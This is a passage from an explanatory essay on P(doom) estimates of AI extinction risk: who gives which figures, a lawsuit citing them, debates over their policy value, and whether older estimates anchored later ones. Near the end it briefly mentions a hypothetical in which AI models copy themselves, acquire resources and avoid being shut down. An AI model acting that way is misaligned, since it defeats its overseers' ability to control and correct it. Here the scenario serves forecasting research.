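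Hinton has given two figures. In June 2024 he said his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he would say 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of other people he respected. Journalists usually quote the 10–20% figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the campaigning book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the figure above 50% and labels it a personal estimate. Both quotations are accurate. The page defines P(doom) as the chance of extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes", so readers have at least some warning that the entries may differ.

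Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". That phrase, quoted by Axios, doesn't include a probability.

Four groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, took the numbers to court in November. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The plaintiffs write near the start of the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, "including the deaths of literally every human being on the planet".

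A few paragraphs later, the plaintiffs go through what the companies' leaders have said. They give no percentage for Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, even though Musk has given one. The only probability they include is Amodei's, which they correctly quote as a risk of about 25% that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They then add that "this threat, according to Amodei", includes a large-scale biological attack. Their source for that is a news story from July 2023, more than two years before he gave the 25% figure.

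In a lawsuit, the 25% figure works as an admission. The plaintiffs need to show that the head of the company believed the danger was large and carried on, whether or not 25% is right. This makes the figure's exact value less important and its exact wording much more important. A defence lawyer would surely point out that "really, really badly" does not mean everyone's death. Hubinger's statement would fit the plaintiffs' opening claim better, though he is an employee speaking for himself. Outside the courtroom, the plaintiffs put nearer dangers first. The full title of Public Citizen's press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

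### Should governments use these numbers at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in July 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept. A probability can provide that justification only if the forecaster can explain where the number came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to do that.

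Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting similar cases in the past, as car insurers do. There are no such cases for extinction by AI, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are arguably too different to help. Forecasters can also reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and forecasters with a strong record on other questions spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the middle half of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 anywhere between 0.25% and 12%, and the median for the other forecasters was 0.38%.

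People normally decide which forecaster to trust by looking at past results. Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that these results can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the risk of rare disasters. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, that one would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 1% floor affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens the score only slightly each time. Under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, the two forecasters' averages differ by roughly ε², or 0.0001, where ε is the 1% floor. Chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

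This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's estimate of 1%. It is weaker against Amodei's figures, because if a forecaster regularly gave 10% to things that almost never happen, the error would soon show in their record. If 10% were right, the chance that none of fifty such events would happen is about 0.5%. The main difficulty with estimates of that size is the earlier one, that skill in forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to superintelligence.

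Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who go into AI research tend to believe that it will change the world, and a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment among those who worry about safety. Policymakers then interpret the numbers as they like. Lina Khan, who chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, cited her P(doom) of 15% as evidence of her optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They want governments to ignore surveys that simply average researchers' guesses, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

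Some replies to critics of these estimates misread their objection. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accuses the critics of misunderstanding Bayesian probabilities, or credences. The critics accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but they argue that these particular estimates have too little to support them.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) makes a better case for putting numbers on risk. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one, much as Ord had argued in defence of his own figures. With numbers, people can also see what would change their minds. If AI helped shut down the American power grid in a cyberattack, someone who had put the risk at one in a million might raise it to one in a thousand, while someone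 who already expected such attacks would hardly move from 10%. Her example of successful forecasting is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus users gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and about 70% two weeks before it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they never doubted forecasts of wars. Hickman herself says that the exact spread of P(doom) figures matters less than identifying the warning signs of a catastrophe.

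The hardest reply to answer came from a reader, Aryeh Englander, in the comments when the newsletter was still called AI Snake Oil. He wrote that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions are unnecessary or would probably increase the danger, as the essay claims. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that help if the risk is high.

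They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That settles the matter only for readers who see the companies' freedom as what is at stake. Harari and colleagues had the opposite rule in mind when they compared AI companies to drug companies, which have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

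## Did the older figures anchor estimates of AI risk?

Several figures for AI risk match older ones. Participants in the 2008 conference survey gave a median 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% was again the median for most of the questions that AI Impacts put to machine learning researchers in 2022 and 2023. Ord's estimate for AI was 10%, the same as the figure in the aeroplane essay. These matches alone don't show that later estimators took their numbers from earlier ones.

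The conclusion that the older figures anchored estimates of AI risk combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The psychological claim is that hearing a number pulls people's own estimates towards it. The historical claim is that the people who published figures for AI risk started from Ord, Bostrom or the 2008 survey. The social claim is that familiar figures have set the range of odds a person can give in public without sounding complacent or unhinged.

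### How anchoring works

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have already heard. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65, according to *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*. Although the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, a 55-point difference between the anchors produced a 20-point difference between the median answers, about 36% as large.

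Later experiments have mostly found the same effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and it remains large after a correction for publication bias. But the effect is much weaker in some experiments. When researchers in Japan repeated the question about African countries with participants' phone numbers as anchors, they found a weak effect in students and none in people recruited through a crowdsourcing service. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* suggests that some participants may have looked up the answer, which nobody can do for the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

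Numbers that people see but don't judge anything against seem to have little or no effect on their estimates. In a large replication project, the effect of these "incidental" anchors was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original study, according to *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications. FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring* summarises another failed replication, from 2020, which did find ordinary anchoring. That study concluded that people have to think explicitly about a number for it to anchor them. Incidental anchors are different from random ones, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?* points out. The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel was random, but they made people compare their answer with it.

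Glimpsing "one in six" in a headline therefore probably does not anchor a reader's estimate. The aeroplane essay may anchor its readers, because its opening question makes them consider a 10% chance of a crash. An interviewer who asked whether the risk from AI was higher or lower than Ord's one in ten would repeat the classic anchoring experiment.

The effect of an anchor also fades. In the experiments reported in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025), researchers gave people random anchors between 0 and 100% for the chance of a recession. The effect had weakened when 895 participants answered a second survey, many of them about a week later. Reading *The Precipice* once in 2020 would therefore hardly explain an estimate someone gave in 2023. Constant repetition might sustain the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

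Most studies of anchoring use trivia questions, on which few people have firm opinions. The exception closest to AI risk is a 1989 study by the psychologist Scott Plous, who found the effect in estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. *Anchoring effect*, a review that cites the study, reports that people usually move towards an anchor even when they try to resist it.

### A tournament and a change of format

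The closest test on extinction itself was a tournament on existential risks that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, it had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts, many in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They made their first forecasts in private, then argued in teams, with cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

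| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI, first forecast | 6% (AI experts) | 0.5% |
| Extinction caused by AI, final forecast | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, gave the first and final AI forecasts in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), another episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger was reluctant to put much weight on the change, because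 news during the tournament might have caused it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion. This is evidence against a strong version of the anchoring claim. Each side looked at the other's numbers for months, and if numbers alone had much influence on committed people, the two medians should have ended up much closer.

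The public's estimates were far easier to change. FRI asked several hundred people, recruited online, for the same probabilities. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the experts' answers and the superforecasters'. FRI then asked the group again, this time showing them a list of eight to ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, though FRI had given them no new information about AI.

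FRI had changed both the answer format and the examples. Readers of its announcement pointed out that people gave percentages the first time and odds the second, and that someone who thinks in percentages may rarely consider anything below 1%. A follow-up suggests that the examples also mattered a good deal. When FRI removed the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have been anchored, or they may have chosen it to mean "as unlikely as anything you can name". Karger was not sure how to interpret their answers.

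The survey shows that many people have a vague belief, something like "very unlikely", and that the question largely determines which number they attach to it. It doesn't show that one in 30 million is the better estimate. The form of the question could also affect the AI Impacts surveys. Their general question had researchers divide 100% among five outcomes, and few people would think of entering 0.000003% for one of them.

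One reader of FRI's announcement asked whether high estimates of extinction by AI were "merely an anchoring bias artifact". An FRI employee, speaking personally, thought the format probably affected the tournament less than it affected the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed but replied that the effect could be much smaller than it was for the public and still be large. If a change of format lowered the experts' figures by a factor of 10,000, for example, their 3% would become about one in 300,000. By September 2024 FRI had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

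The psychological claim therefore has good experimental support for the general public and much less for specialists. None of these experiments tested whether seeing Ord's one in ten or Bostrom's 25% changed people's estimates of AI risk.

### Frightening news without a number

News coverage can also change opinions without supplying an anchor. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other participants saw five, with their opening text, all on one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. To keep the tone the same across subjects, Hoes and Gilardi used real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times.

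Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. People in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, than existential ones.

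A quarter of a point is a small effect from a few minutes' reading, and it isn't anchoring in the strict sense. Participants rated statements on a scale and didn't give probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the shift means a move from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%. The capability question was also ambiguous because it covered how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and a person can believe that AI could destroy humanity without believing that it probably will.

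Campaigners care more about whether people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, alarming news can make extinction seem more plausible without changing most people's priorities.

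### Who started from Ord?

In April 2020, a month after *The Precipice* came out, Aird predicted in *Database of existential risk estimates* that people would rely on the book's numbers as they had relied on the 2008 survey, "perhaps for another dozen years". That survey had only 13 participants, according to Beard and colleagues. Aird feared information cascades as well as anchoring. In a cascade, each person gives some weight to what earlier people said, so a dozen similar estimates may all derive from one original judgement.

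Aird tried to design his database to prevent anchoring. He linked to a blank spreadsheet before the completed one so readers could write down their own estimates before they saw anyone else's. For those who went straight to the list, he hoped a wide variety of figures would "throw anchors in many directions" and partly cancel out.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he wrote that merely knowing Ord's views moved his own "quite significantly" towards them, because Ord was clearly intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer. This is deference rather than anchoring. The number on a wheel of fortune contains no information about the United Nations, but Ord's number reflects years of work, so it may be sensible to give it weight. However, someone who defers to Ord and then publishes a similar figure has not provided an independent estimate.

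A few other people have said they used the older figures. Karger recalled an expert in the FRI tournament who wrote, "I am basing my forecasts on Toby Ord's book". A superforecaster replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence, and the two made no progress. The background material for the tournament's AI question listed seven earlier estimates, including four of 5% and Ord's one in ten, so even participants who had never read Ord could have seen his number.

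Economists have used Ord's estimate too. For the chance of an AI disaster, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites his one in six, of which about ten percentage points come from AI, alongside the 10–25% that company leaders have mentioned and a Metaculus forecast. It describes Ord's estimate as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which changes both the outcome and the time horizon. The EA Forum post *Is it so much to ask*, which seeks one reliable figure for total risk, calls the results of the 2008 survey "more reasonable" than those of Metaculus or the FRI tournament, though out of date.

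There are no comparable statements about the best-known AI estimates. Amodei is not on record as deriving any of the three versions of his estimate from an older figure. Hinton said he lowered his figure out of respect for other people's opinions, but he didn't name Ord or the survey. The claim that older figures anchored AI estimates therefore rests on a few documents, mostly from people in or near effective altruism. There is hardly any evidence that it holds for the executives and scientists whose numbers make the news.

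The tournament also provides some evidence against widespread copying. Superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074% and extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, so they thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. His figures are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the order is reversed. The tournament's nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war, more than five times Ord's figure for the broader outcome. Neither group can have simply adjusted Ord's figures.

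### Comparing the older and newer figures

The last column of this table gives the constant yearly risk that each estimate implies, where its author stated a horizon.

| Estimate of AI risk | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey, median | 2008 | Extinction | By 2100 | 5% | 0.06% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.11% |
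| AI Impacts, question on loss of control, median | 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 10% | n/a |
| FRI tournament, AI experts | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| FRI tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Amodei | October 2023 | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | None | 10–25% | n/a |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Extinction or nearly so | By 2100 | About 3% | 0.04% |
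| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% |

Some of the newer figures that specify a time horizon are higher than the older ones and some are lower. The highest yearly risk is about 200 times the lowest.

Two people giving the same round number is poor evidence that one copied the other, because people who think a risk is serious but unlikely will usually say 5%, 10% or 20%. A shared unusual number would be better evidence. If AI researchers had been borrowing Ord's total, some of them should have given a P(doom) of one in six, or 17%, but none of the well-known figures is that. Hadshar's comparison of the tournament with earlier work does include a total risk of 16.67%, which is evidently Ord's one in six written more precisely than he intended.

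### Other reasons why estimates might agree

People may give similar answers because they accept similar arguments. Ord splits the problem into two steps, building an AI more intelligent than humanity and then losing control of it. Someone who does the same and gives each step about the same probability as he does will get something near 10%, even if they have never heard of him.

The people making these estimates may also belong to the same circle. The 2008 survey came from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. Aird pointed this out in a comment under *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, adding that anyone who found estimates similar to Ord's would want to know how independent they were. Cremer and Kemp (2021) report in *Democratising Risk* that the institute had received over $14 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had given $196 million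 for work on potential risks from AI. This suggests that many people who study the subject know one another's work, though it doesn't mean that anyone chose a number to please a donor. About 42% of the experts in FRI's tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also gave higher estimates, but it is hard to tell whether attending meetups increased their concern about extinction or resulted from it.

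People's estimates of AI risk may depend more on their general outlook than on any figure for AI they have seen. FRI found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A belief that the world is fragile would produce that pattern, but an anchor that applied only to AI would not.

The explanation most favourable to the estimators is that they were responding to new evidence from AI progress, but support for it is mixed. Recent progress explains Hubinger's short horizon more easily than a book from 2020 does. But the median in the AI Impacts surveys stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, although researchers had come to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner. If they had worked out the risk afresh each time, the earlier dates might have changed their estimates. Anchoring on a familiar figure would produce a stable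 median, but so would rounding to the nearest 5%.

In a later project, FRI brought together 22 people, about 11 on each side of the argument. One group put the chance of an AI disaster by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question and hardly changed their estimates. The groups also said how they would react to future events. If independent testers found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the sceptics expected to raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. However, no single question that would have an answer by 2030 was likely to close the gap between the groups by more than about one percentage point.

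Much of this disagreement was about timing. The worried group put the chance of a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Two people's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of 250 over one period and be close over another, even when each has heard all the other's numbers.

P(doom) figures vary widely, which is often the first objection to claims of anchoring. In Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts' answers ran from effectively zero to 99%. The experts can't all have copied one figure, but an anchor can still shift the middle of a group whose members differ widely. To detect such a shift, a researcher would need a comparable group that had never heard the older numbers.

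Field's survey is a more serious problem for the historical claim, because many of the AI experts in it had little familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety. These experts are unlikely to have read Ord's table or the 2008 survey, so their estimates probably came from somewhere else.

### Odds that sound respectable

Of the three claims, the social one has the least evidence. One participant in FRI's tournament, who had put extinction by AI at 22%, suspected that many others treated Ord's one in ten as the pessimists' position and "didn't want to go above it and be even crazier". If so, Ord's figure worked as a ceiling. People who privately thought the risk was 20% might have written 10%, but people who thought it was 2% would have felt no pressure to change their answer.

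That is one person's guess about what other people were thinking. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated what others would forecast, which could have the opposite effect. Someone who wrongly believes their peers say 20% will feel less eccentric saying 30%.

The figures that company leaders give in public fall in a narrower range than the answers in Field's survey. Amodei and Musk have stayed between about 10% and 25%. But leaders have a reason other than anchoring to avoid the extremes. An executive who said 60% would have to explain why the company was still building the technology, and one who said zero would seem careless. They might well give the same figures if Ord and Bostrom had never published theirs.

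Ord put the risk at 10% over a century, and Hubinger put it at "over 10%" over a decade. The use of similar figures for such different periods is weak evidence for the social claim. Perhaps 10% has become the customary figure for a serious warning, and people who are more alarmed give an earlier date instead of a higher number. Two examples can't establish that, and 10% was a popular number long before anyone applied it to AI.

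A researcher could test the claim by asking the same AI experts for an estimate twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names. Half would answer anonymously first, and half publicly first. If the public answers clustered around 10% and the private ones did not, the wish to seem respectable would be a likely cause. Linking the effect to the older figures would also require showing that it was stronger among experts who knew those figures. Until then, the idea that Ord or Bostrom set the range of acceptable odds remains conjecture.
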